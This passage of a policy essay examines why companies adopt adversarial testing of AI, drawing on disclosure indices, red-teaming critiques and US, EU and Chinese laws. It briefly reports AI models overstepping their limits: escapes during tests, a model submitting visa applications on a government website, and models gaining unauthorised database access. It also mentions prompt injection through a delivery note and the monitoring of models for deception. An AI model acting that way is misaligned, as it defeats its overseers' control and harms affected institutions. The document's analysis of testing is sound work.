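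People closer to the companies give the technical explanation. An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues in September 2023 that red-teaming makes up for the lack of good ways to evaluate generative models. An expert in auditing algorithms added that developers hardly know how people will use their models, which makes it difficult even to define harm. Both describe proactive testing, but practitioners explaining the purpose of their work may leave out any embarrassing event that persuaded an executive to fund it.

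Ren and colleagues suggest that press coverage and public scandals can push companies to act on responsible AI, but that testing before release lacks this pressure because nothing has gone wrong yet. If they are right, incidents may do more to prompt repairs than to prompt testing.

Managers may also take up testing because of their training. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, a ten-minute online survey, which they describe as interviews. Concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with education in security (p = 0.017) and work experience in it (p = 0.035). The associations with education and experience in machine learning were not statistically significant (p = 0.101 and 0.056).

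The theory of professional norms predicts this, but the evidence is very weak. With only 12 people, the difference between 0.035 and 0.056 means almost nothing, and neither security result would remain significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons Kakkad and colleagues made. Being concerned about attacks is also very different from paying for a test.

### People nobody interviewed

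Companies' secrecy limits all this research. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 industry practitioners, of whom three accepted (19%), and 60 other people, of whom 19 accepted (32%). These numbers are too small to prove that industry practitioners are more reluctant to take part, but the researchers note that companies often do this work in confidential settings. The practitioners who do talk may be those who have unusually open employers or unusually strong complaints.

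A larger gap is that these researchers looked for people who already did red-teaming or related work. They did not interview, for example, the manager of a shop that had put a chatbot online without testing it. Such a manager might have thought testing was too expensive, trusted the developer's tests, or never heard of prompt injection.

Earlier studies of machine-learning practitioners come closer to this group, and they suggest ignorance more than deliberate choice. Kakkad and colleagues summarise three of them. Boenisch and colleagues questioned 72 practitioners and found low awareness of security and privacy threats, because getting the product to work took priority. Bieringer and colleagues found that some practitioners at small companies did not know about attacks on machine learning or were not concerned about them. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and found that a lack of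 exposure to such attacks, and to the tools for them, was a main obstacle to awareness.

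## What companies disclose about their testing

Outsiders can study a company's testing without an interview if the company publishes something about it. Many developers release a technical report, often called a model card or system card, with each new model, and some also publish safety policies and blog posts. Researchers draw up a list of questions and score each company on whether its documents answer them. A zero means they found no adequate public evidence. The company may still run tests it hasn't disclosed, or may have described its tests too briefly to earn the point.

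### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included red-teaming by their own staff and by outsiders. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored each company on what it had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

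These totals are a poor guide to adversarial testing because only four of the 30 indicators deal directly with red-teaming and its results. Another four cover ways to mark or trace AI-generated sound and images, and companies whose models produce neither received all four of those points automatically.

| Indicator | What the company had to publish | Companies that earned the point (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
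| Internal red-teaming | Evidence of in-house tests that cover misuse, societal risks and national security | 7 |
| External red-teaming | A description of a structured exercise by outsiders | 8 |
| Range of risks | Evidence of tests in all five areas listed in the commitments, including self-replication and the use of tools | 2 |
| Results of adversarial testing | Results of tests of whether the model was fit to release | 5 |

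Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned all four points. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described their methods but did not publish results. This omission matters more than the others because the companies had committed to publishing results but had never promised to publish evidence for the first three indicators.

Five of the six companies that scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators had publicly described some red-teaming or similar tests, according to the appendix in which Wang and colleagues explain every score. The five were Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection and Salesforce. The researchers found nothing for the sixth, Palantir. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones but did not make clear which risks they covered. IBM hired an outside firm and published red-teaming results, which earned it the point for results. Of the 16 companies assessed, 15 would have passed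 if the researchers had asked only whether a company claimed to have done any testing of this kind, but only two met their strictest standard.

The scorers did not always apply the same standard for external red-teaming. Cohere and Nvidia received the point for taking part in the public exercise at DEF CON, and the appendix lists no other evidence for either. Salesforce did not receive the point despite its two external exercises, and neither did IBM despite its contract. The appendix records no evidence of external red-teaming for Amazon, although Amazon's report of using it appears in the entry on results.

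Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. But about half the final scores were ones, so two people scoring at random in the same proportions would have agreed about half the time. The researchers got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement before they settled their differences by discussion. A gap of one or two points between companies means little, but scoring differences can't easily explain the gap between OpenAI's 25 points and Apple's four.

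None of the 30 indicators covers whether a red team can stop a release or how often it tests. The closest one is about whether the company gives its trust and safety team enough resources and authority. Google earned that point because the team's reviews are part of its pre-launch process, and Inflection earned it because its safety team may block malicious users, but neither is evidence that a test result has ever delayed a product.

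### Why early signatories score higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Apple signed in July 2024 and had the lowest score. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74%, while the ten other companies averaged 41%. On the three red-teaming indicators, the members earned 12 of a possible 18 points, and the others earned 5 of 30.

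These two patterns almost entirely overlap, because the seven early signatories were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the average of the companies that signed in September. One company is too few to show that membership matters more than signing early, but the signing dates add little separate evidence.

Forum members' lead is partly automatic, because they earned two of the 30 points for sharing information through the Forum. Without those two indicators, the lead shrinks from 34 percentage points to about 30. The Forum may also have helped members test or write up their tests, because it publishes technical reports on safety practices, partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments.

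More likely, companies that already tested were readier to sign the commitments and join the Forum. Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all begun red-teaming before July 2023, when the first companies signed and the Forum was founded. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. Large developers can also afford more people to write documentation, which raises a score based on documents even if the testing is no better.

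The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. All 16 companies signed, so there is no comparison group, and nobody scored them by the same method before they signed. A difference-in-differences study would need both a comparison group and scores from before signing.

### Thirty AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks with little supervision, such as filling in web forms or updating a company's customer records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents from public information available at the end of 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, eight of them about safety and testing.

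Companies were fairly open about their AI agents in general but much less so about safety. Researchers who reviewed 30 agents found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 92 of the 1,110 fields on other matters, such as price, ownership and technical design (8%). They found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23.

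Staufer and colleagues write "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist, and "none found" when they could not. They also sent the companies their entries and gave them four weeks to make corrections, but only four replied with substantive comments. A company that had tested thoroughly could easily have pointed to the evidence, so a company's silence makes unpublished testing somewhat less likely. But the company may have been unwilling to disclose the evidence, or the request may have gone to someone who never read it.

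This index covers deployers better than the White House scores do, because most of its 30 products run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, often one developed by another company. It lists only four agents as having safety evaluations of their own, as opposed to tests of the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Even four may be too many, since the entry for Claude Code refers to a report on the underlying model, Opus 4.5, though that report has a section on misuse of agents.

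All four come from companies that develop their own models. By contrast, HubSpot sells businesses an agent builder called Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's models. HubSpot reports that an outside firm did a penetration test, but publishes neither the method nor the results. A business that uses Breeze decides what its agent may do and whether a person must approve each action. If the shop bought Breeze, it and HubSpot might each assume that the other had tested the finished agent.

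Agents that businesses configure for their own work had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products. Many of their makers treat safety mainly as compliance and data protection, and might do extensive security work that does not appear in fields about how the agent behaves.

Companies were more willing to invite reports of faults than to publish those they had found. Eighteen of the 30 agents had a bug bounty or a vulnerability disclosure policy. These programmes let outsiders report faults, but they don't show that the company attacked its own product before release.

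### Grades that combine many questions

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine developers. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The part of the index closest to adversarial testing is risk assessment, which has six indicators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed it.

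The grades suggest that the leading developers disclose or do more than the others, much as the White House scores did. But each grade combines six indicators, so it cannot show whether a company uses outside testers. An F could result from a lack of tests or a lack of documents.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, most recently published in 2025, is even broader. Wang and colleagues, who modelled their method on its 2023 edition, describe 100 indicators that range from training data and computing power to a model's risks and effects on society. A developer could raise its total score considerably by disclosing its data sources, without revealing anything new about red-teaming. The answers to individual questions in such an index are therefore more useful than the total for tracking adversarial testing.

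Companies may also disclose less over time. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. A 2024 score may therefore overstate what a company still does, or miss testing that began later.

### Red-teaming as security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk comes close to security theatre, meaning visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they object to treating the word as a guarantee when nobody has agreed what the work must include.

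One study examined six red-teaming exercises, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude and the models at DEF CON. Some testers had a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security, but more often they looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdworkers and members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to provoke, so harder ones may have gone untested. Experts had fewer limits, and in two cases red-teaming lasted six or seven months before release.

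Companies had no common standard for what to report. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. Red-teaming itself did not oblige companies to deal with the risks it found. They often gave few details of their repairs, so Feffer and colleagues found it difficult to tell whether the companies had done so.

All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision against release. Feffer and colleagues suggest this is because an internal team may never recommend blocking a release when that conflicts with its own interests, while an external team may recommend it but usually lacks the power to enforce it.

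The researchers chose their cases by searching for reports and news stories about red-teaming, so they may have missed companies that quietly abandoned a model after bad results and published nothing. Since 2024, Anthropic has held back Mythos and OpenAI has reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests can evidently affect a release at these two companies, though two decisions do not establish a regular practice.

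Companies have good reason to keep some details of their testing secret. If testers find a prompt that gets useful instructions for a biological weapon, publishing it would help the people the tests are meant to stop. Anthropic withheld specific findings from its national-security tests for this reason and began to pilot a process for sharing them with suitable recipients. But the danger comes mainly from publishing the attack itself, so a company could still disclose the cost of the testing, the make-up of the team and the areas it knowingly left untested. Feffer and colleagues recommend disclosures of this kind.

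Another reply is that imperfect testing still finds faults. Feffer and colleagues themselves report that in every case they studied, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge what they call a healthy dose of scepticism about red-teaming, and respond with their experience at Microsoft.

That is enough to reject the view that red-teaming is only theatre. But a company can fix a real fault and still use the same exercise to reassure people about dangers that nobody tested. Majumdar and colleagues also regard red-teaming as a small part of a larger set of tools.

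### Formats for reporting

Since the criticism appeared, researchers have proposed standard ways to report tests. Staufer and colleagues mention two from 2025, "eval cards" for reporting evaluations and "audit cards" for putting them in context. There are many older formats, including model cards and system cards. A common format makes it easier to see what a company has left out, but companies can decline to use it. The ISO and IEC specification on AI red-teaming was still in development when DIN listed it.

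The empty fields in the AI Agent Index suggest that new disclosure formats had made little difference by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as fulfilling them, such as a report six months after signing. In that report, the company could also explain what it had changed because of the commitment, which cannot be determined from the present scores.

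Feffer and colleagues list questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, the organisation should record which version it will test, who will test it and how much risk it will accept. Afterwards, it should state what the testers found, who is responsible for the repairs and how those repairs will be checked. Setting the acceptable level of risk in advance is particularly useful because managers are then less able to raise it when a serious finding threatens the launch date.

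### A record that would show real power

The list of questions describes a single exercise well, but regular testing with power over releases requires a series. Suppose the supplier of the shop's chatbot published this record for a year:

| Version | Tests | Most serious finding | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2–13 February, own red team | A customer could read another customer's address | Moved from 20 February to 9 March, after a second test on 6 March |
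| 4.1 | 4–8 May, own team and a hired firm | Unauthorised discounts in 3 of 50 tries | On time, 15 May; repaired on 2 June |
| 4.2 | None | – | On time, 1 July |
| 5.0 | 7–18 September, hired firm | Nothing serious | On time, 28 September |

The record would be fairly good evidence of regular testing, partly because it includes the version that nobody tested. A company that published reports only for the versions it had tested could hide how often it skipped testing. The supplier should add what changed in version 4.2, so that readers can judge whether leaving it untested was reasonable. It would have repaired the faults in the table by the time it published them, so the disclosure would help an attacker very little. For a fault it could not yet repair, it could give the severity and the date of discovery but leave out the method of attack.

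The delay in March is evidence that testing could hold up a release only if the test caused the delay. The supplier might have missed the February date anyway because another feature was late. It would therefore need to publish the rule that stopped the release, and the name or position of the person who applied it and of anyone who could overrule them. If managers can override a red team's objections in private, the team can only advise. The supplier should also disclose who allowed version 4.1 to go ahead with a known fault, and why.

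Readers would still depend on the supplier's honesty. The hired firm could confirm in its own words the dates and the number of serious findings, including any the supplier preferred to leave out. It would need a contract allowing this without the supplier's approval, and it would be more credible if it did not get most of its income from the supplier.

A record of only on-time releases would be harder to interpret, because the company might have excellent engineers or might have ignored its testers. The dates when serious faults were found and fixed would help to distinguish the two. If the company had ignored its testers, an honest record would repeatedly show serious faults still unfixed at release.

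## Laws, customers and insurers as reasons to test

The supplier in this example published its record by choice. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have mostly left firms like it alone and written their AI testing rules for the companies that train the most capable models. Those companies may have to attack their models, publish an account of whatever tests they ran, or let an auditor check whether they follow their own policies. Only a duty to attack the model guarantees any adversarial testing, because a company can meet the other requirements by honestly reporting very little testing or by following weak policies.

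### Test, account or audit

The most direct rule is *Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

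Article 55 does not specify how long the tests should last, who should do them or what should happen after a bad result. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 is more specific, and companies can use it to demonstrate compliance. Signatories promise to bring in qualified outside evaluators as well as doing their own tests. They are exempt if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched for evaluators and found none. They also promise not to release a model unless they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. In principle, a bad test result can therefore block a release, though each company largely sets its own standard for what is acceptable. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

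China acted two years earlier. Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services able to influence opinion have had to carry out a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard sets numerical requirements for much of the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and passes if at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. It should also keep a list of about 10,000 or more forbidden keywords. Most of this is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming, because the questions are written before the test starts and nobody has to follow up a suspicious answer. The word lists that testers described to Ren and colleagues may be one result of such rules.

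California and New York require large developers to publish an account of how they manage risk. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, they must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to DLA Piper (2025), the framework must describe how they assess dangerous capabilities, how they use third parties to assess risks, and how the results affect decisions to deploy a model. A developer could presumably meet the third-party requirement by stating that it uses none. But California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, so a published promise to test becomes binding.

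New York's RAISE Act has the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must report the results of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require external testing, but readers of the reports will be able to see which developers use it.

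California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the idea, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier draft of California's bill would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to *SB 53*, an analysis of that draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Illinois's SB 315 resembles California's law but adds independent audits, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says these audits start in 2028.

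| Law | Who must comply | Duty | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Do adversarial testing and document it | 2 August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Providers of public services that can influence opinion | Carry out a security assessment, largely with prepared questions | 15 August 2023 | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
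| California, SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 operations | Publish an account of risk assessments and any outside testers | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | Publish the same account; report serious incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
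| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Publish a similar account; undergo yearly independent audits | January 2027 (audits from 2028) | Not given in The Paypers' comparison |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for larger companies. The embarrassment of a public case probably matters more to them than the money.

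### Deployers

New York's law does not cover a shop that runs a chatbot on another developer's model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Article 55 of the EU AI Act likewise binds the company that trained the model. China's rules extend further because they apply to companies that offer a service to the public. However, a company that builds on a model the authorities have already registered can use a simpler procedure.

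Older laws may matter more to a shop. Since May 2018, the EU's data protection law has required organisations that handle personal data to test their security measures regularly, where appropriate to the risk. A European shop whose chatbot can read customers' addresses would struggle to argue that no test was appropriate. But the law does not require the test to be an attack, so a shop might reasonably think that checking its settings was enough.

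US federal agencies also deploy AI, and an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires them to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who receives benefits, before they use it. The memorandum does not require the tests to be adversarial.

A Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, rewards adversarial testing without requiring it. A company that discovers its own violation through adversarial testing or red-teaming can use this as a defence in court. The law applies to deployers as well as developers, but it mainly prohibits intentional abuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, so an ordinary shop would rarely need the defence.

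### Washington's promises

US federal policy on AI testing has moved from voluntary commitments to a reporting duty and back to voluntary commitments. The first commitments were made in July 2023. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes the start of the scheme, which relied on a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order let companies decide how much to test.

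President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a further order telling officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic still tested each other's models in 2025, and OpenAI continued to invite outside assessors, so there is no sign that testing depended on the American reporting duty. However, the EU's duty took effect in August 2025 and could have kept both companies testing.

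The Trump administration changed course in 2026, a shift that Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) connects to models that can find security flaws very quickly, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner did too, but he complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", Newsday reports.

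On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them hacking into systems.
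- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore claim to have kept its word whether an evaluator spent a month attacking the company's controls or a month reading its documents.

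On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, which quotes a White House statement, they will form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim for the board committee to meet by then. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carries a Semafor report that also gives the end-of-December deadline for hiring auditors and calls the accord nonbinding.

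A company could thus hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. This may do little harm, since auditors need time to plan. Anthropic and OpenAI probably have the least to do to meet the deadline, since both had brought in outside evaluators by mid-November. Even at these companies, though, a researcher who studies whether a model might deceive its developer does a different job from an auditor who checks that the company's alarms work.

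The federal government demanded incident reports after the accord but before its deadlines. Anthropic told the government in October that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the response of the administration's AI task force on 9 October in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force's leaders wrote that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents and remedy the harm, and that this "is not optional". They did not explain what would happen to a company that refused.

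Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over these companies. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report at its first formal meeting. The government had therefore announced a duty to report before it had a procedure for doing so, and it had not named a penalty.

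The demand that developers report every escape could give them more reason to contain their tests well, but less reason to search old records, which is where Anthropic found these incidents in late September. The Texas defence does not discourage such searches, because a company that finds its own violation ends up better off than one that never looked.

### Which came first, the rule or the harm

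The EU, California and New York all passed laws to prevent AI disasters that had not yet happened. The EU's law defines systemic risk to include "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety or society as well as actual harm. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not require adversarial testing of general-purpose models. Legislators added that requirement in negotiations after ChatGPT's launch had made such models famous, so ChatGPT's popularity contributed more to the rule than any accident did.

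SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 was meant to prevent potential catastrophes that many experts had warned of, according to the committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The dangers the legislature cited include AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. New York uses the same definition, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers to care in proportion to "foreseeable risks". No known incident caused by a frontier model had reached that scale when the two governors signed the laws, and the test incidents of 2026 did not reach it either.

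Those incidents did make one of the fears more credible. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) observe that once-hypothetical risks are now documented concerns, and mention models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They also note that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois, which suggests that legislatures imitate each other much as companies do.

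The federal measures of 2026 followed events more closely. The June order came after Anthropic had shown what Mythos could do but before anyone had reported serious damage from it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the order as a reaction to cybersecurity risks. The accord came 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and Infosecurity Magazine connects the accord's clause on hacking to a series of disclosures by three of the signatories. The October demand came about a day after Anthropic contacted the State Department.

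Governments therefore responded to harm fastest when they asked for promises, and laws with fines took much longer. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and signed amendments in March 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. At that pace, a bill passed the day after the attack on Hugging Face would take effect in early 2028.

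The leading developers began red-teaming before they had a legal duty to do so. Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all started by April 2022, more than three years before Article 55 applied. Nobody had yet proposed the rule, so they could hardly have been preparing for it. The laws might still make their testing more regular, involve more outsiders or stop them from cutting it when money is short. California's and New York's reports will provide some evidence of whether they do, if researchers compare them over several years.

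The timing is even weaker evidence that Article 55 led deployers to test. The World Economic Forum's two surveys, one before it took effect and one after, found a steep rise in security reviews of AI tools, but few of the organisations surveyed train models large enough to fall under it.

### Contracts and security questionnaires

A customer can ask for testing before any law requires it. Before a large retailer gives a supplier's chatbot access to its order records, it may send a security questionnaire, require a yearly test report or reserve the right to run its own attacks. Tam, a lawyer, advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations, strengthen their own testing and restrict what AI systems may do. If companies follow such advice, some of the duties that states have placed on developers will reach deployers through contracts, but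 the recommendation is not evidence of how many companies have acted on it.

How much a customer can achieve depends on what it can withhold. The card companies could require yearly penetration tests because few merchants could do without card payments. The hypothetical shop has no such power over the company whose language model it rents. It can choose a different supplier, but that supplier's standard contract may be no better. A bank or a government department could negotiate harder.

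The US government is a very large customer, and Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* describes a 2025 order that requires language models sold to federal agencies to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A developer might test its model for bias to meet those terms, but it would not need to check whether an intruder could extract an agency's records.

Questionnaires also encourage symbolic adoption, because almost any supplier can say that it red-teams its AI. A customer would learn more by asking for the date of the last test, the version tested and the number of serious findings still open. A supplier that has to give these details will find it harder to rely on one brief test from two years ago.

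### Insurers

Insurance can discourage or encourage testing, depending on the policy. Suppose a leak has a 10% probability and would lose the shop $10 million, of which an insurer would pay $9 million. The shop then has no reason to spend anything on protection, just as when its customers bore that share. If the insurer excludes AI from the policy, the shop bears the whole loss, and the best amount for it to spend on protection rises to $216,000.

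In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that adopts them gives its customers a reason to test their AI systems. But some customers will not read the exclusion until they make a claim, and others may switch off their chatbots instead.

An insurer can also keep offering cover but require testing. Almost half the companies in Pentera's survey said their insurers required proof of penetration tests on their AI systems, but the survey cannot show whether the companies were already testing before insurers required it. Some insurers may accept a single page from a supplier as proof.

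Insurers can't easily tell what testing is worth. They can set a sensible discount for sprinklers because they have records of many fires. Cyber insurance has produced enough claims for Marsh McLennan to compare them with security exercises, but insurers have far fewer claims involving AI. Until they have more, their conditions about red-teaming will probably reflect what underwriters have heard is good practice, so they may lead organisations to copy one another more than to learn what reduces losses.

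### Voluntary standards

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and its July 2024 supplement for generative AI recommends red-teaming. Companies can follow both without any outside check. Mondaq reports that the administration planned to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, and advises deployers that still care about those risks to add to it. A company that uses the framework as its only checklist might look for fewer kinds of harm after the revision.

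Companies have much more reason to follow a voluntary standard when a law or contract refers to it. Texas offers a defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's generative AI supplement and discover a violation through their own internal review, and the EU lets companies use its code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Customers can also write a standard into their contracts. The European standard that ETSI adopted in December 2025 requires testing before release, and it could matter to deployers mostly through such contracts.

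Nobody seems to have published an independent study of whether contracts, insurers or standards have made any company start adversarial testing of AI. For ordinary security, Gandal and colleagues' Israeli data link a government directive to more precautions, but the firms that followed it may already have been more vigilant.

Policy renewal dates would allow a stronger study. Suppose an insurer starts requiring a yearly red-team test for every policy that renews after 1 July. A company whose policy renews in July has to test almost a year before a similar company whose policy renewed in June, and neither is likely to have chosen its date with AI in mind. If many more of the July companies are testing by Christmas, the requirement is very probably the reason. The insurer already has nearly all the data needed for this comparison. The same method would work for a large customer that adds a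 testing clause to its suppliers' contracts as they come up for renewal.

### For and against compulsory tests

The best argument for a mandate is that it reaches firms that would otherwise never start testing. A firm whose customers bear most of the loss may have no financial reason to test, and more information about the risk will not change this. Competition can make this worse, as with the Chinese shopping platform that aimed to be the second least compliant firm. Under a general rule, a firm that tests carefully knows that its rivals have to pay for tests too. The history of earlier security measures also supports a mandate, because many late adopters acted only when a rule required it.

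However, a rule needs enforcement, and the shop's figures show roughly how much. Suppose its customers bear $9 million of the $10 million loss, and the law makes the shop spend $216,000, the best amount for everyone together. The shop's own expected loss falls by about $68,000, so obeying the law leaves it about $148,000 worse off. If inspectors catch one in ten of the shops that ignore the law, the fine has to exceed $1.48 million to make obeying the less expensive choice. An authority that asks every shop for a test report would notice every missing report, so a fine of about $150,000 could be enough.

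The main objection to mandates is that they tempt companies to do the minimum, for example by putting little work into a required report. Under China's standard, a company can fail 100 of 1,000 prepared questions and still pass, and it need not look for harms missing from the list. Kwon and Johnson's research on American healthcare organisations suggests a similar drawback. Early investment seemed to help less where a law applied, although the laws themselves were associated with far fewer failures. If both results are right, compulsory spending achieves less per dollar than voluntary spending but may still be worthwhile because more firms spend.

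California's approach has a different weakness. Developers write their own frameworks and the state fines them for violations, so a careful lawyer has reason to recommend promising little. The Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies weakened key safety commitments, which is consistent with this, though growing competition would explain it at least as well.

Ziosi and colleagues defend the design because a government that acts too early may entrench a rule that does not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. This argument makes sense for tests of whether a model could help build a weapon, because the methods are still changing. It is less persuasive for the shop's chatbot, because testers already know how to hide an instruction in a delivery note and the database repair that stops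 it is ordinary engineering.

A shortage of competent auditors is a practical reason to delay requiring audits. California's draft gave the industry until 2030 to grow, and Illinois will start in 2028. The six White House signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but they are rich companies and can do so much more easily than thousands of deployers could. If a law required every business with a chatbot to hire an outside red team next year, many would presumably buy the cheapest service available, and inexperienced firms would enter the market to sell it.

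A narrower mandate would avoid some of these problems. It could apply only to AI systems that hold other people's personal data or can spend their money, since deployers of those systems have the most reason to ignore the loss. Small firms could use their own staff for the first tests. The regulator could require each firm to report how many serious findings have stayed open for more than 90 days, as CISA did with federal agencies' ordinary vulnerabilities, instead of prescribing questions. Firms might respond by searching less thoroughly, so the regulator would also need to attack a few systems itself and compare its findings with the firms' reports.
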